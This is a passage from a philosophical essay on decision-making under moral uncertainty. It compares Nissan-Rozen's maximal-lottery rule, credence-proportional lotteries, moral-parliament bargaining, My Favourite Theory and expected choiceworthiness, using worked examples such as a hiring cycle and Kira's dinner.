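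One could also say that morality sometimes fails to rank two acts. Nissan-Rozen replies that when a person must choose, a missing ranking amounts to indifference, since neither gives her a reason to pick one act over the other. But indifference and a missing ranking differ in a way he does not discuss. If she is indifferent between A and B, any small improvement to A should make it the better choice, whereas if morality does not rank A and B, it may not rank B and a slightly improved A either. A person who allows for gaps in the ranking can therefore avoid some of the preferences that produce cycles.

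The Expectation condition is the assumption most open to doubt. Nissan-Rozen says that anyone who rejects it needs a replacement. Without one, a person could be nearly certain both that A is better than B and that a 99% chance of B with a 1% chance of A is better than the reverse. He would accept a weaker condition that rules this out without leading to another impossible result, but he does not know of one.

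But the condition treats the probability that an act will turn out better as the probability that it is the better act to choose. Suppose an act has a 0.6 chance of saving one extra life and a 0.4 chance of causing a thousand deaths. Someone who is certain that more lives are better than fewer should have a credence of 0.6 that the act will turn out better than doing nothing. She should also be almost certain that it is the wrong choice, whereas the condition would give her a credence of 0.6 that it is the right one.

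The case of the villages has the same weakness. Anyone who thinks each death is equally bad will be certain that X is the best act, despite the credences of 5/9 and 3/5. Nissan-Rozen says the person is drawn to X at first and then begins to doubt, because the villages differ in other ways, such as the age of their inhabitants and how much they give to charity. But he allows that, even with these doubts, she may still be certain how the three outcomes rank. His condition is plausible for someone who has no idea how large the moral differences are, and few people are in that position when counting deaths.

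The remaining assumptions are the Likelihood condition and transitivity. Nissan-Rozen does not think he can give up either in the search for a complete moral theory, and he leaves that problem unsolved. For a single decision, however, he relaxes transitivity, because he finds it unacceptable to recommend an act that the person herself thinks is probably worse than another. She can ignore a cycle that involves only acts she cannot perform and choose the available act that beats the others, but she needs another rule if the cycle involves acts she can perform.

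### Adding lotteries to the options

His proposed rule is never to choose an act if another available act is more likely than not to be better. In a cycle like the one in the hiring example, choosing any of the options breaks this rule. But the manager can follow it if he may also choose by lottery, because there is always a lottery that is at least as likely as not to be better than each alternative.

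Nissan-Rozen proves this by imagining the person playing a game against herself. Each player picks an option or a lottery over options, and receives a payoff equal to the credence that her choice is better than the other player's. If both choose the same option, each receives one half. The game is symmetric, since both players have the same choices and payoffs. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy and neither would gain by switching. That shared strategy is the lottery, because if any alternative were more likely than not to be better than it, a player would gain by switching to that alternative.

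An older result, John von Neumann's minimax theorem, is enough for the proof. Define the margin of a over b as

m(a,b) = q(a,b) − q(b,a)

Margins make the game zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. For lotteries x and y, let G(x,y) be the average margin of x over y when the two draws are independent. The proof then takes three steps:

1. By the minimax theorem, the game has a value v. One player can guarantee herself at least v on average, and the other can hold her to v.
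2. The players could swap places without changing the game, so v must equal −v. The value is therefore 0.
3. So there is a lottery x that guarantees at least 0, which means that G(x,y) ≥ 0 for every option or lottery y. Nothing beats x.

### The lottery in the hiring example

The manager's credences are 0.70 that A is better than B, 0.75 that B is better than C, and 0.55 that C is better than A. The margins are therefore 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of hiring A, B and C. The lottery is unbeaten if it has an average margin of at least 0 against each applicant:

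- against A: 0.10c − 0.40b ≥ 0, so c ≥ 4b
- against B: 0.40a − 0.50c ≥ 0, so a ≥ 1.25c
- against C: 0.50b − 0.10a ≥ 0, so b ≥ 0.2a

Together these give a ≥ 1.25c ≥ 5b ≥ a. The chain begins and ends with a, so all its terms are equal, which means a = 5b and c = 4b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the manager hires A with probability 0.50, B with 0.10 and C with 0.40.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 0.50 because B's margin over C is 0.50, and B gets 0.10 because C's margin over A is 0.10. The three margins in this example add up to 1, so they need no scaling.

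Nissan-Rozen tries to make this intuitive with three patients, i, j and k, who need the same kidney. The doctor thinks that i is probably a better choice than j, j than k, and k than i. The only objection to choosing i is that k is probably better. Nissan-Rozen therefore reasons that i should get the kidney to the extent that k should not, and he measures that extent by the doctor's credence that j is better than k.

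This reasoning does not lead to his formula. If the manager made each applicant's probability proportional to the credence in the comparison between the other two, A would get 0.375, B 0.275 and C 0.35. The average credence that A is better than this lottery is about 0.54, so A beats it. The formula works because it uses margins, and the kidney story does not explain why margins should matter.

Becoming more confident that an applicant is better than a rival can also lower that applicant's probability in the lottery. Suppose the manager's credence that C is better than A were 0.51 instead of 0.55, with the other two credences unchanged. C would then get a probability of about 0.43 and B would get 0.02. When the credence rises to 0.55, C's probability falls to 0.40 and B's rises to 0.10. This does not make the lottery beatable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probabilities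 reflect how strong the case for each applicant is.

In the case of the villages, the unbeaten lottery gives X, Y and Z one third each, as Nissan-Rozen calculates. His general formula would instead give Y, the act with the most expected deaths, a probability of about 0.44, and X would beat that lottery. The results differ because the Expectation condition leaves out states in which two acts lead to the same outcome, as Y and Z do in one state and Z and X do in another. The formula is correct when the options never lead to the same outcome, as in the hiring example. The correct lottery over the villages is not very attractive either, since it leads to 226 expected deaths, compared with 200 for X.

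With more than three options, several lotteries can be unbeaten. Suppose A is probably better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, all with the same credence. Suppose also that A and C are evenly matched, as are B and D. A lottery that gives each option a one-quarter chance is unbeaten, and so is one that gives A and C a one-half chance each. Nissan-Rozen shows that the person can use any unbeaten lottery, because between any two of them, each is as likely to be better than the other as to be worse.

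### The same rule as a maximal lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines a maximal lottery for an election in the same way. For each pair of options a and b, it subtracts the number of voters who prefer b to a from the number who prefer a to b. These majorities are the payoffs in a symmetric zero-sum game, and the maximal lottery is the game's solution. Dividing the majorities by the number of voters turns them into Nissan-Rozen's margins and does not change the solution. His lottery is therefore the one that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, with credences in place of shares of voters.

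Nissan-Rozen does not make this connection, and he cites neither Kreweras nor Fishburn's work on the voting rule. He does cite another 1984 paper by Fishburn, on a theory of individual choice that allows intransitive preferences. In that theory, a function measures how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another, and its value changes sign when the two lotteries swap places. Margins behave the same way, so Nissan-Rozen can say that his result does not depend on his two conditions. He mentions that a theory based on expected regret would also work.

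The lottery differs from the credence-proportional rule, which would hire A, B and C with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Nissan-Rozen's simplest example can hide the difference, because if the manager had a credence of one third in each of his three rankings, both rules would give each applicant a one-third chance.

The credence-proportional rule and Nissan-Rozen's rule can also disagree completely. Suppose there are four applicants, and the manager has a credence of one third in each of three rankings, from best to worst: ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. No ranking puts B first, so the credence-proportional rule never hires B. But for each of the other applicants, the manager has a credence of two thirds that B is better, so Nissan-Rozen's rule always hires B.

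### When he thinks a lottery is justified

Nissan-Rozen treats a lottery as a last resort. A person should first compare each pair of acts, and follow her judgements if she is certain of them and they are consistent. If she is uncertain but can assign comparable values, she should maximise expected moral value. Otherwise she should look for an act that no other act is likely to beat. If a cycle prevents this, she should reconsider the evidence and revise her credences as far as her time allows. She should use the lottery only if the cycle remains.

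It follows that a tie or a close call does not by itself make a lottery better than choosing directly. If two patients are alike in every morally relevant way, Nissan-Rozen's account permits a lottery between them but does not favor it. If one has a slightly better chance of a successful operation and the doctor has no moral doubts, the doctor should choose that patient. Nissan-Rozen disagrees here with Broome, who defends lotteries on grounds of fairness and thinks they can be right in such cases.

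In his most detailed case, ten patients need one kidney. The doctor ranks them by age, by the chance of a successful operation, and by all other considerations together:

| Consideration | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | i | j | k | the other seven |
| Chance of success | k | i | j | the other seven |
| Everything else | j | k | i | the other seven |

If the doctor weighs these considerations and reaches a consistent ranking, the patient at the top should get the kidney. If she gets a cycle among i, j and k instead, she should hold a lottery among those three. The other seven get no chance, because she is certain that each of the three is a better choice than any of the seven.

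Nissan-Rozen says that the lottery also satisfies the motivational demand, since the person does not think that any alternative is more likely than not to be better. This is true before the draw. But after the lottery selects A, say, the manager still has a credence of 0.55 that C is better, and if he is free to change his mind, the Likelihood condition requires him to hire C. It would then require him to replace C with B, and B with A. The lottery gets him out of the cycle only if he commits to the result, and he needs a reason to keep that commitment once he knows the result.

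The lottery also depends on the Expectation condition, which Nissan-Rozen uses to compare it with each applicant. By that condition, the manager's credence that A is better than the lottery is exactly 0.50. But he could look at what each of his three moral views implies about the lottery itself:

- The view that ranks the applicants A, B, C favours simply hiring A, and he has a credence of 0.45 in it.
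- The view that ranks them B, C, A favours the lottery, and he has a credence of 0.30 in it.
- On the view that ranks them C, A, B, in which he has a credence of 0.25, the answer depends on the gaps. The lottery offers a 0.40 chance of someone better than A and a 0.10 chance of someone worse. It is the better choice unless A's advantage over B is at least four times as large as C's advantage over A.

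On this calculation, the manager's credence that A is better than the lottery is either 0.45 or 0.70, depending on gaps he may be unable to measure. Nissan-Rozen can reply that this is why the manager should use comparisons alone. But the manager can know that the gaps matter without knowing their size. If he compares lotteries by what each view implies about them, his credences no longer average in the way the minimax proof requires, so the proof no longer guarantees that an unbeaten lottery exists.

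## The case for following each moral theory in proportion to credence

Supporters of the credence-proportional rule take each moral theory's recommendation as it stands, so they do not need the comparisons between pairs of options that Nissan-Rozen makes.

The simplest version is Jacobs's *sortition model of moral uncertainty*, in which a person draws a theory by lot and follows it until her credences change or a fixed interval, such as a day, has passed. She then draws again. Jacobs lists ten advantages of the model but is not convinced by it, and expects the best answer to be some form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. One reader pointed out that the theory she draws today may recommend that she rig tomorrow's draw in its favour.

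### Influence that depends only on credence

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls the underlying principle *Proportional Say*. A theory's influence should depend on one's credence in it, not on the scale of the numbers it assigns to options. The credence-proportional rule applies this principle literally. It uses only the option that each theory ranks first, so it can include theories that assign no numbers.

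This is useful because it is hard to put theories on one scale. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd uses an example from Brian Hedden and William MacAskill. Under total utilitarianism, we should maximise the sum of happiness, and under average utilitarianism, happiness per person. Suppose the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, this change matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. We could make the stakes equal by multiplying the weight of average happiness by 12 billion. But then adding only 1 billion people, with a 0.1% fall in average happiness, would matter about 83 times as much on the total view. Lloyd concludes that no exchange rate is plausible in every case. A defender of comparisons can reply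 that the stakes need not be equal in every case, but she still has to say which rate is correct.

A common scale also allows a theory with very little credence to determine the choice. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor who is almost certain that she should give to a malaria charity, but has a slight credence in a religion according to which a different charity saves souls from eternal damnation. Suppose that credence is 0.001, and that on the religious view the second charity does a million times as much good as the first. Expected choiceworthiness then favours the second charity by about a thousand to one. Under the credence-proportional rule, she gives to it with a probability of 0.001, however high the stakes are on the religious view.

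The same feature makes the rule insensitive to stakes that many people would want to count. If the donor moved her credence from one theory to a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much, her probabilities would stay the same. Lloyd accepts this result because he thinks it makes no sense to say that one theory's stakes are larger than another's. When people say that killing animals would be far worse if animals had the same rights as humans, Lloyd takes them to be comparing killing animals with a benchmark within each theory, such as killing a human being.

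Jacobs also thinks it is an advantage that a theory with a small lead in credence doesn't decide every choice. If someone has a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another, My Favourite Theory gives the second no influence. A shift of 0.02 in her credences can then reverse every decision on which the two theories disagree. Under the credence-proportional rule, the same shift changes her probabilities by only 0.02. This is a better argument for one person's lottery than fairness is. But she is less likely to choose the best option by drawing lots than by always choosing the option most likely to be best.

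### Splitting a theory into near-copies

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.60 in utilitarianism and 0.40 in Kantian ethics, and the two recommend different acts. She then realises that utilitarianism comes in two versions, one that measures welfare by pleasure and one that measures it by satisfied preferences. She finds the two versions equally plausible, so she has a credence of 0.30 in each. Both versions recommend the same act.

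| Rule | Credences 0.60 and 0.40 | Credences 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Utilitarian act | Kantian act |
| Credence-proportional rule | Utilitarian act with probability 0.60 | Utilitarian act with probability 0.60 |

Her confidence in utilitarianism has not changed, yet My Favourite Theory now requires her to do the opposite. Newberry and Ord give a more extreme case, in which someone has a credence of 0.90 in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 0.10 in egoism. Egoism is then her favourite theory, so she may have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, have proposed a way to decide what counts as one theory, but Newberry and Ord think it has problems too.

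This is a strong objection to My Favourite Theory, but it doesn't show that anyone should draw lots. My Favourite Option adds up the credences in the theories that support each act, so it recommends the utilitarian act both before and after the split. The maximal lottery depends on pairwise credences, which the split doesn't change.

### Indifference and unequal stakes

If the theory drawn permits more than one option, the draw does not settle what to do. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.20 in a theory that permits punching someone and 0.80 in theories that forbid it.

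| | Theory 1 (0.20) | All other theories (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Punch | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Don't punch | Permissible | Permissible |

None of these theories gives her a reason to throw the punch. The principle of moral dominance rules out an option if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. But the sortition model allows her to punch if she draws theory 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also note that the lottery is not well defined when a theory ranks two options equal first, but they set the problem aside.

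A natural repair is to discard the options that the first theory rejects, draw another theory to choose among the rest, and continue until one option is left. The person can never end up punching anyone, because sooner or later she will draw a theory that forbids it. Nihilism has no influence, because it is indifferent between all options.

But the repair works only for exact indifference. Suppose theory 1 ranks punching very slightly higher:

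| | Theory 1 (0.20) | All other theories (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Don't punch | 0.0001 | 1000 |

The probability of punching is now 0.20, although it would be 0 if theory 1 were indifferent. A supporter of the rule may object that the two columns have no common scale, so we cannot call one preference trivial and the other grave. But the person can see the problem without a common scale by comparing this choice with others she faces, one theory at a time. On theory 1 it may be among the least important choices of her life, and on the other theories among the most important. Lloyd's benchmarks allow this kind of comparison.

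Lloyd gives another case in which ignoring stakes leads to bad results:

| | Theory 1 (0.51) | Theory 2 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 |

B is almost the best option on both theories, but a person following the credence-proportional rule never chooses it because it isn't the best on either. She draws A or C, and the probability that her choice is worth −10 on the true theory is 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.50.

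Some later versions of the sortition model use runoff rounds to give more weight to prohibitions. In the simplest, the decision-maker first removes every option that any theory forbids, then draws a theory and uses it to choose among the rest. Every theory therefore has a veto. If a theory with a credence of 0.01 forbids every option except the one it ranks highest, the decision-maker will choose that option unless another theory forbids it.

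A milder version has three rounds, with a new draw in each. The theory drawn first removes the options it forbids, the theory drawn second removes those it is neutral about, and the theory drawn third removes all but the best. In the second punching table, if the middle round removes neither option, she punches only if she draws theory 1 in the first and last rounds, which has a probability of 0.20², or 0.04. This version also helps in Lloyd's case, where B is chosen with a probability of about 0.50 if a rating of −10 means that an option is forbidden.

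The drawback is that probabilities no longer match credences. Suppose a theory with credence p forbids an option that every other theory ranks first. If the middle round again removes neither option, the theory blocks that option with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.36 when p is 0.20. A theory therefore has more influence if it forbids an option than if it merely ranks the option lower, which violates Proportional Say.

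Another variant replaces the draw of a theory with a geometric method. Suppose three theories rate two options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each theory is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its rating of A and whose vertical coordinate is its rating of B. The three points form a triangle. The person picks a random point inside the triangle and chooses the option with the higher rating there, so if she picks (2, 3), she chooses B. B has the higher rating in 11/12 of the triangle's area, so she chooses A with probability 1/12. With more theories, she picks a point from their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the theories' points.

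Every point inside the hull is an average that gives some weight to every theory, so a dominated option can never win. Adding a near-copy of a theory hardly changes the hull's shape. But the method needs ratings on a common scale, and a theory with very large ratings can stretch the hull towards the option it rates highest. The method also doesn't use credences, so it doesn't follow theories in proportion to them. Only theory 2 favours A, yet someone with a credence of 0.90 in theory 2 would choose A with a probability of just 1/12.

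### Bargaining before the draw

In Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Stakes affect the outcome through the bargaining before the vote, when delegates in the imaginary parliament can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise.

The lottery gives even a majority a reason to bargain. Suppose 51 delegates represent theory 1 in Lloyd's case and 49 represent theory 2. Under majority voting, the 51 could choose A and get 10, so they have no reason to accept 9 from B. Under the lottery, without a deal, the 51 can expect only 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, and the 49 can expect −0.2. Both sides do better by agreeing on B, which then wins for certain. Each side compares only its own numbers, so the bargain does not require a common scale.

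Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study this kind of bargaining mathematically, using a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. For two theories with credences p and 1 − p, it selects the option or lottery that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

where u₁ and u₂ are its values on the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of what happens if there is no deal. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies the whole expression by a constant and leaves the choice unchanged. A theory therefore cannot dominate by claiming enormous stakes. Splitting a theory into two copies also makes no difference, because x^r × x^s = x^(r + s).

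With only two options and two theories that disagree, bargaining between the theories can lead back to the credence-proportional rule. Suppose each theory values its favourite at 1, and both the other option and the absence of a deal at 0. If p is the credence in theory 1 and λ is the probability of choosing its favourite, the bargaining solution maximises λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p). This requires p/λ = (1 − p)/(1 − λ), so λ = p. If we add a third option worth 0.7 on both theories, it is chosen with certainty whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. This justifies the proportional lottery better than Jacobs does, as a fallback for people who cannot find a good compromise.

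However, the foundation depends on what happens if the theories don't reach a deal, and nothing about moral uncertainty settles that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities: a credence-proportional lottery, an outcome as bad for each theory as its worst available option, and doing nothing. They suggest choosing whichever gives satisfactory results. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the published version of the paper they call this an open question.

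The result also depends on which decisions the delegates consider together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can fund either support for the homeless or work to reduce the risk of human extinction. On one theory, killing is slightly better than letting two die, but reducing extinction risk matters far more. On the other, supporting the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but not killing matters far more. If the delegates consider both choices together, they agree that she should not kill and should fund the work on extinction. If they consider each choice separately, she faces two even lotteries, with a 0.25 chance of both killing someone and neglecting extinction risk. Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend combining all the choices she can decide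 on now, which gives the better answer here.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate their approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among a view on which only human welfare matters, one that also counts pigs but not clams, one that counts all animals, and one that forbids eating pork.

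| Permissible? | Human Welfare (0.40) | Vertebrate Welfare (0.30) | Animal Welfare (0.10) | No Pork (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, while My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which is permissible with credence 0.50. Newberry and Ord think expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry, because the stakes are higher on the views that give animals moral weight or forbid pork.

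A simple draw may not settle which meal Kira eats, because No Pork permits both the linguine and the curry. If she draws again whenever she draws No Pork, its 0.20 is split between those two meals in proportion to the credence in the other views that favor each. The views that prefer linguine to curry have a combined credence of 0.70, and the view that prefers curry has 0.10, so 0.175 goes to the linguine and 0.025 to the curry. Overall, she eats the pie with a probability of 0.40, the linguine with 0.475 and the curry with 0.125.

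Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry. Sixty of the hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie, the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. But Human Welfare ranks the curry last. Its forty delegates would do better under any lottery that gave the other meals a chance, so they would agree to the curry only in return for votes on some other decision. If Kira likes linguine almost as much as pie, a deal on linguine seems more likely. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Newberry and Ord do not say which formal model of bargaining the delegates should follow, and without one it is hard to be sure what the delegates would choose.

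In the hiring example, the delegates cannot agree on anyone unless they trade votes on other decisions. Each applicant comes last on one of the manager's three views, and the delegates for that view would prefer the lottery to hiring that applicant for certain. Bargaining therefore helps least in the three-way cycles where the manager most needs an answer.

### Avoiding an unlucky draw

If the delegates reach no deal, the lottery can select an option that almost none of them support. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it. You have a credence of 0.10 in a theory that requires you to push him and 0.90 in one that forbids it. No compromise is possible, so under the credence-proportional rule you kill George with a probability of 0.10. One of the paper's three authors finds the lottery plausible, and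 another finds it wildly unattractive.

Newberry and Ord avoid such draws by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Bostrom proposed the same trick in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Because the delegates are imaginary, we can suppose they never find out that there is no lottery. They still have a reason to compromise, and George is not put at risk by a random draw.

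Critics call this ad hoc, and it gives up much of what made the lottery attractive, because a minority view has no chance of winning unless its delegates can make a deal. In the hiring example, A gets the job every time with 45 votes, just as under My Favourite Theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar method and defend it by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite course of action. But "draw a number from 1 to 10, and push George only if it is 1" is also a definite instruction. The real reason for removing the draw is that acting on the unlikely theory would be terrible if that theory is false, and this counts against proportional lotteries in general.

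The trick can also produce a worse result than the lottery. Suppose eight theories, each with a credence of 0.11, have different favourite options but agree that X would be terrible. A ninth theory, with a credence of 0.12, favours X. The eight theories' delegates expect a lottery, in which X would have a 0.12 chance even if they united behind one alternative, so they vote for their own favourites. X then wins with 12 votes out of 100, although the person is 88% sure that it is terrible. If the delegates could vote for a lottery over the eight other options, they could unite behind that, but the person would then have to draw lots after all.

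### Dividing resources instead of drawing lots

People can sometimes follow several theories at once. In Lloyd's main example, J has a credence of 0.60 in a theory on which she should donate to global health and 0.40 in one on which she should help future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks it is appropriate for her to divide her donations 60/40 between the two causes. Kaczmarek and colleagues agree and say the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has divided its money among competing worldviews in roughly this way.

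Maximising expected choiceworthiness usually recommends giving everything to one cause. Suppose each theory says that a dollar does five times as much good when spent on its own favourite. If J gives h% to global health, the expected value is

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

This is 308 for the 60/40 split but 340 if all the money goes to global health. Lloyd relies on the intuition that she should split the money anyway. He admits that similar intuitions can mislead investors. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and people offered the reverse often put four fifths into stocks. He says his intuition about moral theories survives reflection better, but other people may not share it.

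Lloyd supports the intuition with a model in which each theory has an agent who owns a share of J's money and can trade with the others. Trading matters because simply dividing the money can waste it. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor with equal credence in a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so the agents agree to spend everything on those.

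Trades over time also let a theory have more influence where more is at stake. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. The first decision matters more on one theory, and the second matters more on the other. If the agents divide each sum equally, the result is worth 750 on each theory. If each agent instead controls the decision that matters more on its theory, the result is worth 1,100 on each.

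Proportional division can also keep morality from becoming too demanding. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or donate them to save a child's life. He mostly believes a theory that permits either, but has some credence in one that requires him to donate. They say he may donate everything, or only the share that matches his credence in the demanding theory. This case has the same structure as the punching example, since donating everything is permissible on both theories and buying the car is wrong on one. Anyone who accepts their view of it therefore cannot treat moral dominance as an absolute rule. The cases may differ because George has a personal reason to want the car, whereas nobody has a reason to throw the punch.

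When a resource comes in indivisible units, Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each unit. With 60/40 credences and n units, the first theory's expected share is 60%, with a standard deviation of √(0.24 ÷ n). That is 49 percentage points for one unit, about 5 for a hundred, and about half a point for ten thousand. A proportional lottery over many small units therefore gives almost the same result as proportional division.

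Despite this continuity, someone could favor dividing J's donations without favoring a lottery for the manager's job. Dividing the money is appealing because both causes are sure to receive some of it, whereas a single lottery gives everything to one side. On a risk-averse theory, a guaranteed 60% of the money would be better than a 0.60 chance of all of it. The manager has only one job to give, so he cannot give any of his three views a guaranteed share.

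## The case for choosing without chance

If the manager simply wants to hire the best applicant, drawing lots makes him less likely to succeed. Under the credence-proportional rule he hires A with a probability of 0.45, and he has a credence of 0.45 that A is best, so the probability that he hires A and is right is 0.45². Adding the same figure for B and C gives

0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355

If he always hires A, he is right with a probability of 0.45. The maximal lottery is right with a probability of 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.355, the same as the other lottery. The two lotteries are always equally accurate in a cycle that comes from three rankings like these. No lottery over the applicants can do better than 0.45, because its accuracy is a weighted average of the three credences, the largest of which is A's.

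Many people match probabilities anyway. In a standard psychology experiment, participants repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If one comes on 70% of the time in random order, many participants guess it about 70% of the time and are right on about 58% of trials. They would be right on 70% if they guessed that light every time, and practice, feedback and payment lead many of them to switch to doing this. These results are a reason to distrust the intuitive appeal of matching, although they concern guesses about facts and so don't show how anyone should handle a moral question.

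Accuracy provides a good argument against lotteries, but it is a poor criterion for choosing among the alternatives because it treats every wrong choice as equally bad. The judge in the earlier example would maximize accuracy by convicting the defendant, even though she has a credence of 0.65 that conviction is the worst of her three options.

### Following one theory or one option

My Favourite Theory follows the theory with the highest credence, and My Favourite Option selects the option most likely to be permissible. Both give A the job when all three applicants are available, but they can select different applicants if someone withdraws.

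| Applicants available | My Favourite Theory | My Favourite Option |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | A |
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | A | C |

My Favourite Theory avoids the cycle because the manager follows the same consistent ranking every time. Under My Favourite Option, his choices between pairs form the original cycle, and A loses the job if B withdraws, even though B was not going to get it. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) counts this difference as an advantage of My Favourite Theory.

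Some problems with My Favourite Theory are easy to repair. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a view on which abortion is permissible and a radical view on which he may sabotage abortion clinics. If he may follow either view, he could sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule, he must stick with the view he did not violate on Wednesday. If a person's favourite theory permits everything, she must follow her second favourite, and so on.

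My Favourite Theory's sensitivity to how finely one divides theories is harder to remove. Gustafsson replies that anyone who thinks certain near-identical theories should be grouped together must have some way of telling which theories are versions of one another, and that My Favourite Theory can use it too. But he has given up the rule because it can require a series of choices that is worse in expectation, according to every theory, than some other series.

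Both rules also ignore how much is at stake.

### Expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If the theories supply numbers on a common scale, a person can average them using her credences as weights:

EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest average.

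The usual argument for it is a Jackson case, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which the sensible choice is one the person knows is not the best. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has one dose of medicine and two patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She is evenly divided on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Chimpanzee's welfare does not matter (0.50) | It matters greatly (0.50) | Expected choiceworthiness |
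|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Split the dose | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All to the chimpanzee | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but either alternative has an even chance of being extremely wrong. Susan can never split it under My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option or the credence-proportional rule, because neither view ranks splitting first. The maximal lottery is little better, because if her credence in the first view rises to 0.51, giving the human the whole dose beats both alternatives by 0.51 to 0.49 and is selected with certainty.

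One might object that a conscientious person would not knowingly do something wrong. MacAskill and colleagues answer that she would not do what she believes is wrong when she could instead do something she believes is right. Susan has no such alternative, since she doesn't know which of the other two options is right.

Expected choiceworthiness is transitive because it gives each option a single number. Suppose the manager can rate the applicants on a common scale from 0 to 10:

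| | View 1 (0.45) | View 2 (0.30) | View 3 (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5.75 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0 | 6.60 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.00 |

The rankings and credences are the same as before, so he still has a credence of 0.70 that A is better than B. But he now hires B, who is nearly as good as A on the first view and far better on the second. If anyone withdraws, the order of the other two stays the same. The result depends heavily on the ratings. If B's rating on the first view were 2 instead of 8, B's total would be 3.90 and he would hire A.

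MacAskill and colleagues also argue that moral uncertainty should be handled by the same decision rule as factual uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is sure that she must not eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about the factual question of what chickens experience or the moral question of what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be worth a lot of effort to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

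Even if moral truths are necessary, it can make sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true. The digits of π are necessary too, but someone who has not worked out the 1,000th digit can reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is.

### Finding a common scale

The main objection is that moral theories lack a common scale, as Lloyd's example of total and average utilitarianism illustrated. Gustafsson adds that using a single unit for all theories would not help without a reason to choose one conversion rate over another, which theories rarely provide.

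One reply is that people do make such comparisons when the case is extreme enough. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can choose a life with the most pleasure and almost no self-realisation, a life with the reverse, or a life with nearly the most of both, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The third seems clearly the right choice. Yet James Hudson used these two goods as an example of values that nobody could compare.

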